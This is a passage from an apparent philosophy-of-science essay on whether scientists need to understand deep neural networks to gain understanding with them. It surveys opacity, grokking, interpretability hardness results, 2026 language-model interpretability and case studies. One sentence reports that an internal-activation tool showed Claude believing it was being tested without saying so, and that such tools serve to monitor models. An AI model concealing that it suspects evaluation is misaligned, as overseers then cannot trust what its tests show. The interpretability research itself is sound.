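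It is harder to find anyone who thinks the learned algorithm is impossible to understand in principle. Freeborn's 2026 preprint *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* describes an argument by Prasetya that comes close. It relies on Philip Kitcher's theory that to explain something is to derive it from a small stock of reasoning patterns that also cover many other things. Prasetya argues that to explain a network's output, we would have to trace millions of weights through a derivation that applies to hardly any other network, so on Kitcher's theory we can't explain it. Erasmus and Brunet reply that an explanation that unifies little is still an explanation. Prasetya's argument also assumes that we have to trace the weights one by one, which we wouldn't have to do if the weights together carried out some simple procedure.

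The opposite view is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that research into the mechanisms of networks cannot succeed unless the principle is true.

### Where opacity comes from

Humphreys gave the best-known definition of opacity, which Søgaard (2024) quotes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot possibly know all the factors that matter to the claims she bases on it. Humphreys also recognised a weaker kind of opacity, where the scientist does not know them all at the time. Research may remove this weaker kind but not the stronger one.

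Even the stronger kind of opacity only rules out knowing all the relevant factors. A meteorologist might know the six features that matter most to her network's storm forecasts, and roughly how it combines them, without knowing all the relevant factors. Her network would still be opaque by this definition, but she might know everything she needed to explain a storm.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three kinds of transparency. Suppose the weather network gives an absurd forecast one Tuesday. The meteorologist has functional transparency if she knows which algorithm the network follows, and structural transparency if she knows how the program's code carries out that algorithm. She has run transparency if she knows what happened when the program ran that Tuesday, on that computer and with those data. For example, a faulty memory chip may have caused the error. The code for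 a network is often short and easy to read, but people still lack functional transparency because the algorithm is in the weights.

Søgaard further divides the lack of functional transparency into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data led to its weights.

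Søgaard then asks which properties of networks are enough to cause either problem. Writers have blamed their size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinearity, their hidden units with no defined meaning, and their training on small batches in a particular order. He tests each property by adding it to a small model that everybody finds easy to understand.

Most of these properties don't make a network hard to understand by themselves. The most common activation function is no harder to follow than an income tax that starts above a certain threshold. A hidden unit that combines two inputs can be as easy to understand as mass, which is volume times density. But size alone is enough for inference-opacity. A simple program might judge film reviews by weighing positive words against negative ones. We can follow it when eight words outweigh four, but not when thousands of words outweigh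 thousands of others.

A network trained in small batches is training-opaque unless the order of the examples is guaranteed to make no difference. This is true even of a network with only two weights, because their final values may depend on the order of many thousands of examples, which usually nobody has recorded.

Søgaard's claim about size seems right for unaided humans and wrong for anyone who can look for patterns. The multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, and a child can understand it. A large network is hard to understand only if no short description fits it well. Søgaard's own proposal for reducing opacity allows for this. He compares an account of a network to a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, which has to leave out more if it is half a page long than if it is a full page. If f̂ is the network's function and g a simpler account of it, the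 task is to find the g that minimises

D(f̂, g) + λ × size(g),

where D measures how far g departs from the network and λ says how much we care about brevity. How good the best g is will vary from one network to another.

### A network that adds

For one much-studied network, g is very short and D is very small. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network had learned to add modulo a prime number, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by the prime. They used 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with more than 200,000 weights. They trained it on the answers to about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

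At first the network memorised those answers and did no better than chance on the other sums. Long after it had reached perfect accuracy on the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Freeborn stresses that without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the network never got past memorising.

The algorithm the network learned turns numbers into angles. With the prime 7, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. To add 5 and 4, we add their angles and get 257.1 + 205.7 = 462.9 degrees (allowing for rounding). That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

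The network stores each number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the prime and k is a whole number. It combines two numbers by means of the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This is 1 if c is the correct remainder and lower otherwise. For 5 + 4 with k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

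With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several values of k and adds up the scores. Two numbers that are neighbours when k = 1 are about 111.5 degrees apart when k = 35, so the wrong one scores only −0.37.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The network's scores were concentrated on a few frequencies (values of k), whereas a network that had memorised the sums would show no such pattern. Removing those frequencies, but not the others, damaged the network's performance. They also found that the circular structure had begun to form well before the accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

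Later the same year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. For 5 and 4 the halfway point lies at 231.4 degrees, and doubling that gives 462.9 degrees, as before. The score is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

so it also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both leave the remainder 2. The first algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 both times. The halfway method gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and the point between them is close to the centre. Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on details of its design.

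Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Someone who thought that a halfway network added angles might predict all its outputs correctly and still be wrong about how it worked.

So scientists can understand some networks, even ones with far too many weights to keep track of. But Nanda and colleagues, like the physicists who simulated their own particle collisions, already knew the regularity their network had to find, so they learned a lot about the network but nothing about addition. The regularities behind a disease may also be far more complex than addition.

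### What the hardness results prove

Computers could do much of this work on larger networks, so it matters how hard the search is. Oh cites two sets of proofs, by Bassan and colleagues (2024) and by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), that common interpretability tasks are typically NP-hard or worse. If a problem is NP-hard, nobody knows a method that solves every case without the time needed growing explosively as the cases get bigger, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

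Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits, which are parts of a network that do a particular job on their own. A typical question is whether a given network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network. They proved that many such questions are intractable for ordinary layered networks, and that many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found some less ambitious questions that computers can answer efficiently.

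Other proofs concern explanations in terms of the inputs. A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose a doctor has a network that reads 46 yes-or-no entries and wants a sufficient explanation with at most five. There are only about 1.55 million sets to try, which a computer can list easily, but checking one set of five may require considering 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, ways of filling in the other 41 entries. Problems that ask whether some choice works in every such case belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. The hardest of them are probably harder than the NP problems.

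*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) identifies interactions between inputs as one source of the difficulty. It studies additive networks, which add together the results of small networks that each take only a few inputs. If each small network takes one input, a computer can find the smallest sufficient explanation with a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs, though each check can itself be a hard problem. But if the small networks take several inputs together, the search can be as hard as it is for networks in general, even when the number of inputs to each small network is small and fixed.

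Another popular explanation is the counterfactual, the smallest change to a patient's record that would have changed the network's prediction. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the known results and concludes that such explanations are often hard to compute. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, even finding one close to the best is hard.

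These worst-case proofs show that no efficient method will work for every possible network, if the conjectures most computer scientists accept are true. But the networks that training produces may be much easier. Similarly, Blum and Rivest proved decades ago that fitting even a three-unit network to a set of examples is NP-complete, yet people now routinely train networks with billions of weights.

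The proofs also mostly concern explanations that are the smallest possible or come with a guarantee. The doctor would probably be happy with a list of seven entries when five would have been enough, or with one that holds for nearly all patients. The proofs don't establish whether a person could understand the algorithm once somebody found it. They give a good reason not to expect a method that explains every network perfectly, but that is far from showing that nobody can understand the networks scientists use.

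### Large language models in 2026

Most of the effort in this field has gone into language models. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are right to be concerned that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work". But he thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. He was describing what developers understand now, not what they could understand.

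One reason for pessimism had been that single units, or neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading theory, networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons because the same neuron can help represent several concepts. Researchers had to train a second network to separate the concepts before they could study the first network.

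Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. He retrained the old image network with modern design improvements, keeping its size and data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately. Only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

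A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of another Qwen model and described each neuron in words. A second AI model then used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but random text is an easy comparison. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would pass this test almost every time. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though some probably do.

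Scientists could also know what every neuron does without knowing the algorithm the network has learned. A list of a car engine's parts and what each does leaves out much about how they work together, and a language model has far more parts.

Anthropic's researchers have become less ambitious about understanding networks fully. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed for a complete account of networks' mechanisms, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and over the past year the team has turned to work that should help with AI safety within 18 months. Nanda, who had taken the addition network apart, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions are partly about priorities,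 since Lindsey says that the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it urgent to have tools that work now. So the change is some evidence that full understanding is a long way off, but not that it is impossible.

Lindsey's team is having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of a language model. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training the copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible forces the description to carry information about the numbers. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the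 descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could converge on a description that is false when read as plain English but helps the second copy predict the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by independent methods. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, although Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

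The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's later output, and uses these estimates to identify the concepts that the layer represents. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Like the scientists in Sullivan's examples, interpretability researchers who use the translation tool are trying to understand something, here a language model, with a network whose workings they don't understand. They deal with this as Sullivan would recommend, by collecting outside evidence that connects the tool's output with its target. So far they have learned quite a lot about what the model represents at a given moment, but much less about how it gets from one representation to the next.

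Tools like these could help a meteorologist who suspects that a pattern of activity in her weather network represents rising air. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for such a claim from Harding. First, the pattern has to carry information about rising air. Second, the network has to use that information, so its forecasts should get worse if she deletes the pattern. Third, if she copies the pattern from a forecast with rising air into one with still air, the network should mistakenly treat the still air as rising. She can run all three tests today, but only if she has already thought of rising air as something the pattern could represent.

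### Learned patchworks

Even with perfect tools, scientists might find networks hard to understand. Freeborn argues that networks usually learn a patchwork of separate solutions, each good for one region of inputs, and only occasionally learn a single rule that covers every region. He compares the patchwork kind to a student who has memorised that 7 + 5 = 12 and 13 + 9 = 22 without learning how to add.

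He gives three reasons. Patchwork solutions are plentiful, since a network flexible enough to memorise shuffled labels can also fit real data piece by piece. They are easy to find, because gradient descent makes many small adjustments, and fixing one region at a time is simpler than finding a rule that several regions share. They are also stable, because once a patchwork gets the training examples right, the error is near zero and further training is unlikely to replace it with a more elegant solution.

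The addition network replaced its patchwork with a general rule because weight decay kept pushing it towards a simpler solution and a simple rule existed. Large language models often don't make this change. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that the language models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when a number in the sum falls within a certain range, and the model combines many such partial clues to produce the answer. These models had learned arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and nothing pushed them towards the general rule.

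This is compatible with Goodfire's results, because every patch in a patchwork may be clear. But it limits what people can do with a complete account. If a network's knowledge of anaemia consists of 50,000 separate rules of thumb, researchers might be able to read each one and still lack an account short enough to reason with. Freeborn points out that making the network bigger won't help, since it would still be a patchwork.

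He presents this as a tendency with exceptions. Some designs build in a symmetry or a conservation law and so leave less room for patchworks. A network trained only on the moves of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. A patchwork may also sometimes reflect the world accurately. Anaemia has many causes with little in common, so a good account of it may well need separate pieces. A doctor who found several unrelated mechanisms in her network shouldn't assume that it had missed a deeper one.

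### What theory explains about generalisation

Since the experiment with shuffled labels, theorists have paid more attention to which function training picks out of the many that fit the data. They understand this well for linear models. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. The weights (1, 1) and (1001, −999) both fit this example, but for the new inputs (1, 0.9), the first pair gives 1.9 and the second gives 101.9.

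If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, it always changes them by equal amounts, because the two inputs are equal. It therefore stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. Gradient descent also finds the solution with the smallest weights for linear models in general when they start from zero and training minimises the squared error, even without a penalty for large weights.

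Mathematicians have extended this kind of result to extremely wide networks, in which each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. For some linear models, they can also say when fitting noisy data exactly does little harm. This helps explain double descent, a surprising pattern that Freeborn describes in his longer paper. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises around the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then falls again.

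These results don't cover most of the networks that scientists use, because the hidden layers of those networks learn new features during training. Researchers have a plausible explanation for why the addition network learned the circular algorithm. The algorithm can produce confident answers with smaller weights than a memorised table needs, so weight decay favours it. But researchers could work this out only after they had found the algorithm.

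*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers know some dependable regularities about deep networks in general, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance and that a model trained on new data tends to forget old data. These regularities usually hold only in settings very similar to those where people found them, unlike the law of gravity, which applies to both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. They also concern overall performance, so knowing that a larger network would probably make fewer mistakes doesn't help a psychiatrist anticipate what her network will do with an unusual patient.

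### What happens to "currently"

The Negative Thesis is about what scientists currently know, so progress in research on networks can turn it from false to true. That would not prove Sullivan right, because the change would have come from scientists gaining the better understanding of networks that her critics said they needed.

If scientists knew enough about deep neural networks in 2022, when the thesis got its name, they still know enough in 2026, provided that they have since learned more about the same kind of network. But they could know enough in 2026 without having known enough in 2022, so the 2026 version of the thesis is weaker and easier to defend. If a meteorologist used an interpretability method invented in 2026 to find out how her network predicts storms, and explained the storms with what she found, she would support only this weaker version. To support the original, she would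 have to show that she could have done the same with saliency maps and similar methods available in 2022.

The thesis would get even weaker as research progressed. If scientists one day knew everything people can know about networks, the thesis would mean only that they don't need to know more than that to understand a phenomenon with a network. This would be true of every phenomenon anyone could ever understand that way, and Sullivan certainly meant to claim more.

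Knowledge of networks is also growing unevenly. Most of the new tools are for language models, and the newest language models are in some ways harder to understand than older ones. Someone who says that scientists currently understand networks well enough should therefore specify the kind of network and the kind of knowledge, as well as the date. A psychiatrist who uses a network to analyze hospital records in 2026 may know little more about it than she would have in 2022, if nobody has tried the new tools on it.

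## Cases in which networks led to scientific insight

Scientists have used models they only partly understand to learn about the climate, the universe, knots and antibiotics. For each case, we can ask what they learned, and whether it explains why something happens or only shows what is correlated. We can also ask whether anyone had to understand the model better to learn this, and how much of the evidence came from outside the model. A single clear success would establish the strict version of the Negative Thesis, but not the looser one.

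### The climate with and without human influence

In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ask when a model built from data can help scientists understand the climate. As Beisbart describes it, their example is a random forest, not a network. It learned to predict monthly changes in the Earth's average surface temperature from forcing, which is roughly the change in the net flow of energy into the atmosphere. They ran it with and without the forcing from human greenhouse gas emissions, and only the run that included this forcing reproduced the observed warming.

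To conclude that people have caused at least some of the warming, we need what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. Suppose a baker makes two loaves the same way, except that only one contains yeast. If only that loaf rises, the yeast is at least part of the cause. This works only if nothing else that affects rising differs between the loaves. If the baker also left the loaf with yeast in a warmer room, the warmth may have caused some of the difference.

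Keeping a model's other inputs the same is easy on a computer, but it is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose a researcher trains a model on volcanic eruptions, changes in the Sun and the number of television sets in the world. Television sets and greenhouse gases both rose greatly in the twentieth century, so the model would probably reproduce the warming with the television sets and fail to do so without them. The researcher changed only one input, but the television sets stood in for greenhouse gases, which the data left out.

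The climate study is much less likely to have this problem, because physicists know a lot about what warms the atmosphere. Knüsel and Baumberger reject the claim that models built from data must be either unnecessary or inadequate for understanding. They think such a model is useful when scientists can argue from background knowledge that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and can make the model simple enough to grasp. If they are right that people must be able to grasp the model, the stronger version of the thesis is false, but the Negative Thesis itself may still be true.

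Beisbart thinks that scientists could do the same with a network without detailed knowledge of its inner workings, which is an important concession from a critic of the thesis. On Grimm's view, someone who knows that emissions caused the warming already understands a little of why it happened. If Grimm is right, one good application of the method to a network could establish the strict version of the thesis, even for explanatory understanding.

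Beisbart adds that identifying one partial cause falls far short of a full explanation. The random forest does not show how greenhouse gases warm the air. Physicists already knew that, and they needed such knowledge to choose the inputs. A psychiatrist who used the method to study schizophrenia could not be nearly as confident that her records covered every cause, and learning more about her network would not solve that problem.

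### A stand-in for simulations of the universe

Cosmologists want to know why matter in the universe forms clusters with large gaps between them. They can simulate the process by starting with matter spread almost evenly and calculating how gravity makes the slightly denser regions grow. One team's simulations used more than 16 million particles, each representing a vast number of real ones. The outcome depends on a few numbers called cosmological parameters, such as the amount of matter. Cosmologists usually cannot measure these numbers directly, so they look for the values that produce the distribution they observe.

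Cosmologists can't run a simulation for every combination of parameter values, because five parameters with ten possible values each already give 100,000 combinations. In *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, Meskhidze (2021) examines a way around the problem. Cosmologists run a limited number of simulations and use them to train an emulator, a model that estimates the results of the simulations they didn't run. Katrin Heitmann's team needed only 37 simulations for an emulator that matched ten test cases to within 1%. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing smooth curves through known points. Another team used a neural network, which covered a wider range of values but needed roughly ten times as many simulations.

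Meskhidze argues that an emulator can give cosmologists whatever understanding the simulations give them, even though it contains no physical laws. The explanation of why matter is distributed as it is in our universe includes the values of the parameters, which cosmologists can find with the emulator. Matter forms clusters across a wide range of those values because gravity acts on small differences in density, and cosmologists know this from the theory and the simulations.

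Meskhidze distinguishes a black box, whose workings investigators cannot see, from the "method of ignoration", in which they deliberately ignore workings that make no difference to their question. The name goes back to the physicists William Thomson and Peter Tait. On this view, cosmologists who use an emulator are ignoring the details of simulations whose physics they know, rather than facing a black box.

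The emulator is much closer to Sullivan's factorial routine than Deep Patient is. Cosmologists have no short formula for the results of a simulation, but they know what the emulator is supposed to compute, and they can check any answer by running the simulation itself. The network's weights are therefore a matter of implementation, and the Negative Thesis holds. It holds because the network imitates a well-understood model, whereas nobody has a simulation of schizophrenia for Deep Patient to imitate.

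Climate scientists have similarly trained networks to replace the part of a climate model that handles convection, the rising of warm air. Beisbart reports that Jebeile, Lam and Räz concluded that such networks are not radically different from older statistical tools when it comes to understanding. Räz, who helped to name the Negative Thesis and then attacked it, can accept this conclusion without contradicting that attack. The scientists understand the rest of the climate model, and Jebeile and colleagues doubt that the network captures the processes behind its output.

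### From a network to a theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however we move or stretch the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected, but did not know precisely how.

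Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes how Davies, Veličković and colleagues found a connection in 2021. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there had to be some connection. They then measured how much each input mattered:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

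Here L is the network's error on an example, xᵢ is the input in question, and the sum runs over all N training examples. The three inputs that stood out were the real and imaginary parts of a number μ and another number, λ. Both numbers describe the geometry near the knot.

The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured a relation between the slope and the signature, constructed knots that violated it, and refined it into a theorem, which they proved. There is a constant c such that, for every knot K with these geometric invariants,

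|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³.

σ is the signature and vol is the volume. The injectivity radius, inj, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Twice the signature therefore has to be fairly close to the slope unless the volume is large or the injectivity radius is small. If the injectivity radius halves, the permitted gap becomes eight times as large.

Averaging over many examples avoids one weakness of a single saliency map. For the function x₁ × x₂, the gradient at (1, 0) gives x₁ no weight. Averaging the absolute values of the gradient's components over all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives each input a weight of 1/2.

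Duede uses the case to argue that opacity matters less in discovery than in justification. Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea from what shows that it is true. The network drew attention to a few quantities, but what shows that the theorem is true is the proof, which doesn't involve the network. Duede accepts that opacity is a serious problem when people treat a network's output as the finding, as they do with a diagnosis. So the argument doesn't defend the Negative Thesis for every use of networks.

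A natural objection is that the mathematicians interpreted the network when they used gradients to measure which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden. The mathematicians could have tried different combinations of inputs to see which predicted best, and the gradients only saved computing time.

This is a good reply to an objection about justification, but the Negative Thesis is also about what people need to know to reach an explanation. From the 78% alone, the mathematicians could tell only that some connection existed. They also had to find out what the network's success depended on (whether they used gradients or trial and error doesn't matter here), but they could do so with methods that existed in 2021. The case therefore supports the thesis, though not the stronger version on which scientists need to know nothing about the model. They may well have come to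 understand why the signature and the slope are close, since a good proof can show that, but the network contributed nothing to the proof.

### Forecasting aftershocks

Duede's other example involves even less knowledge of the network. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into cells five kilometres across and trained a network to forecast which cells would have aftershocks following a large earthquake. The network gave a cell with an aftershock a higher score than a cell without one 85% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing theory.

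The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities. Three of these quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. One was the maximum change in shear stress, the stress that makes rocks slide past each other. Duede says geophysicists had not considered the three quantities relevant before. Seismologists could judge a theory that used them on its own merits, without finding out whether the network represented them internally.

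In 2019, Mignan and Broccardo weakened this example by showing, in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, that a two-parameter logistic regression forecast aftershocks as well as the 13,451-parameter network. DeVries and colleagues may still have learned something with an opaque model. But seismologists could have made equally good forecasts with a formula they could read, so the network's success is probably better evidence that the old theory was weak than that there was a pattern only a network could find.

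### Laws and concepts inside networks

Lemos and colleagues (2023) went further than the knot researchers and extracted a law of nature from a network. According to Beisbart, they trained it on the observed orbits of bodies in the solar system. The network was a graph in which each point represented a body and each line represented a force between two bodies. They also built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other). The network had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

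They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces that the network had computed. It found Newton's law of gravitation:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant.

Beisbart objects that the researchers could recognise an explanation in the network only because they had built so much of it in. An astronomer who had never thought of forces could not have designed this network. Beisbart also points out that the regression shows only that some numbers in the network match the Newtonian forces, and that people have to interpret those numbers as forces. Both points are right, but the researchers did not build in the inverse square of the distance, which is a substantial part of the explanation. The case shows that scientists who already have a good theoretical framework can sometimes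 get a missing law from a network. The researchers had to examine what the network computed internally, but they did so with existing tools.

Other networks have recovered familiar concepts with less help. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, discuss experiments by Iten and colleagues, who forced a network to pass all its information through a layer with only a few units. When they trained it to predict the position of a swinging pendulum, those units came to encode the two constants in the pendulum's equation, the spring constant and the damping constant. When they trained it on the positions of planets as seen from Earth, the units encoded angles as seen from the Sun.

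The researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists already had names for them. Boge and de Regt worry about networks that use concepts nobody has. They cite Ilyas and colleagues, who removed every useful feature from a set of images except those that a little noise can destroy, then trained a network on what was left. The network still did well on ordinary test images, so it had learned real, predictive patterns that people hardly notice.

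Scientists may still be able to grasp an unfamiliar concept. An astronomer who had never thought of putting the Sun at the centre could plot the numbers from the small layer against time. She would see that they changed far more regularly than the positions of the planets in the sky, and might work out why. But she would have to look inside the network to do this.

### Testing what a network has learned on people and bacteria

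A study of chess shows that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a network. AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of activity inside its network that distinguished its chosen plans from worse ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games. Then they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

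With four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The players also learned to find good moves, which is different from being able to explain why the moves are good. Still, this is the sort of case Räz and Beisbart need, because the researchers found the concepts by studying the network's internal activity with a new method. A defender of the thesis can reply that grandmasters had already picked up ideas from AlphaZero's published games, such as advancing the rook's pawn early, without anyone looking inside the network. People can probably learn a good deal from watching the network play and more from studying how it works, which counts against the looser version of the thesis but not the strict one.

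In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used networks to look for antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory, trained networks on the results, and used them to predict the activity of 12,076,365 others. In promising compounds, they searched for a small part of the molecule that was enough on its own for the networks to predict high activity. They then tested 283 compounds. One class that shared such a part worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced infections in mice.

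The researchers used the networks as functions from molecules to scores, and did not need to know what any unit did. They learned which chemical structure goes with antibiotic activity, and the laboratory tests gave them good reason to believe it. That is useful knowledge about a class of drugs and may be the beginning of an explanation. But to explain why the compounds kill bacteria, scientists have to find out what the compounds do to a bacterial cell. They can investigate that with experiments on bacteria, whether or not they learn more about the networks.

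### Learning from the model as a whole

The search for antibiotics relied on what the networks did as a whole. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this approach into a general proposal. They start from the fact that every part of a traditional scientific model usually stands for something. In their example, a researcher called Laura studies pupils in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She predicts a pupil's grade in mathematics with the formula

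10.46 + 0.77x,

where x is how far the pupil's grade in Portuguese lies above the average of 12.55. The number 0.77 has a clear meaning. If one pupil's grade in Portuguese is a point higher than another's, the formula predicts a grade in mathematics that is 0.77 points higher.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on everything the data contain about the pupils, including their age and their parents' education. The average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight can be interpreted as a fact about pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that studying the parts one by one will help, because networks spread what they represent over many parts. They propose using the whole model to answer a question about the world instead.

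Laura wants to know what grade in mathematics to expect from pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. She first checks that a perfect predictor could answer this question, and finds that it could if she averaged its predictions over all the pupils with that grade. She then averages her own network's predictions in the same way. If it predicts mathematics grades of 11, 13 and 15 for the three pupils who got 14 in Portuguese, her estimate for that grade is 13. Finally, she calculates how uncertain her estimates are, given that the network is imperfect and the data are limited. She finds that the two grades are strongly related between about 8 and 17 in Portuguese. Outside that range, there are few pupils and the estimates are very uncertain.

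Laura has to average over realistic pupils. An auditor may feed the network impossible combinations of features to see how it reacts, but Laura would learn nothing about pupils from the results. Many attribution methods rely on such combinations, so they may be suitable for an audit but misleading for science.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that scientists need methods of interpretation to learn from networks. This counts against the stronger version of the thesis, but some suitable methods already existed in 2022, so the proposal fits the Negative Thesis quite well. Its main limitation is that it generally yields associations and not causes. Laura cannot conclude that extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's mathematics without further assumptions or experimental data. The proposal is also hard to apply to images, because scientists rarely have questions about single pixels. Laura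 also didn't need a network, since she could have averaged the pupils' actual mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their approach mainly where the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future.

### Whether networks explain vision

Neuroscientists also use networks as models of the brain, particularly of the ventral visual system, a series of brain areas that help us recognise objects. Some networks trained on images are much better than traditional models at predicting how neurons there respond to new images. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe the dispute over whether these networks also explain how the system works.

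Those who think deep neural networks explain vision say that a network can share the important features of the visual system without matching it in every detail. For example, its layers might correspond to successive brain areas even if it learned in a way that no brain could. Opponents say that the networks only predict, and that using them to explain vision means explaining one thing we don't understand in terms of another.

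The Negative Thesis is least plausible when a network is supposed to explain vision because it works the way the visual system does. Opponents have a strong argument that scientists then have to know how the network works. An exact copy of a brain would predict everything the brain does, but scientists who had no idea how the copy worked would be no closer to knowing how the brain does it.

Networks may still help answer other questions about vision. Suppose neuroscientists want to know why certain neurons respond to edges. If networks trained to recognise objects regularly develop similar units, this suggests that detecting edges is useful for recognising objects. The neuroscientists would need to know what task the networks perform, how they were trained, and what the units respond to, but not how the rest of each network works.

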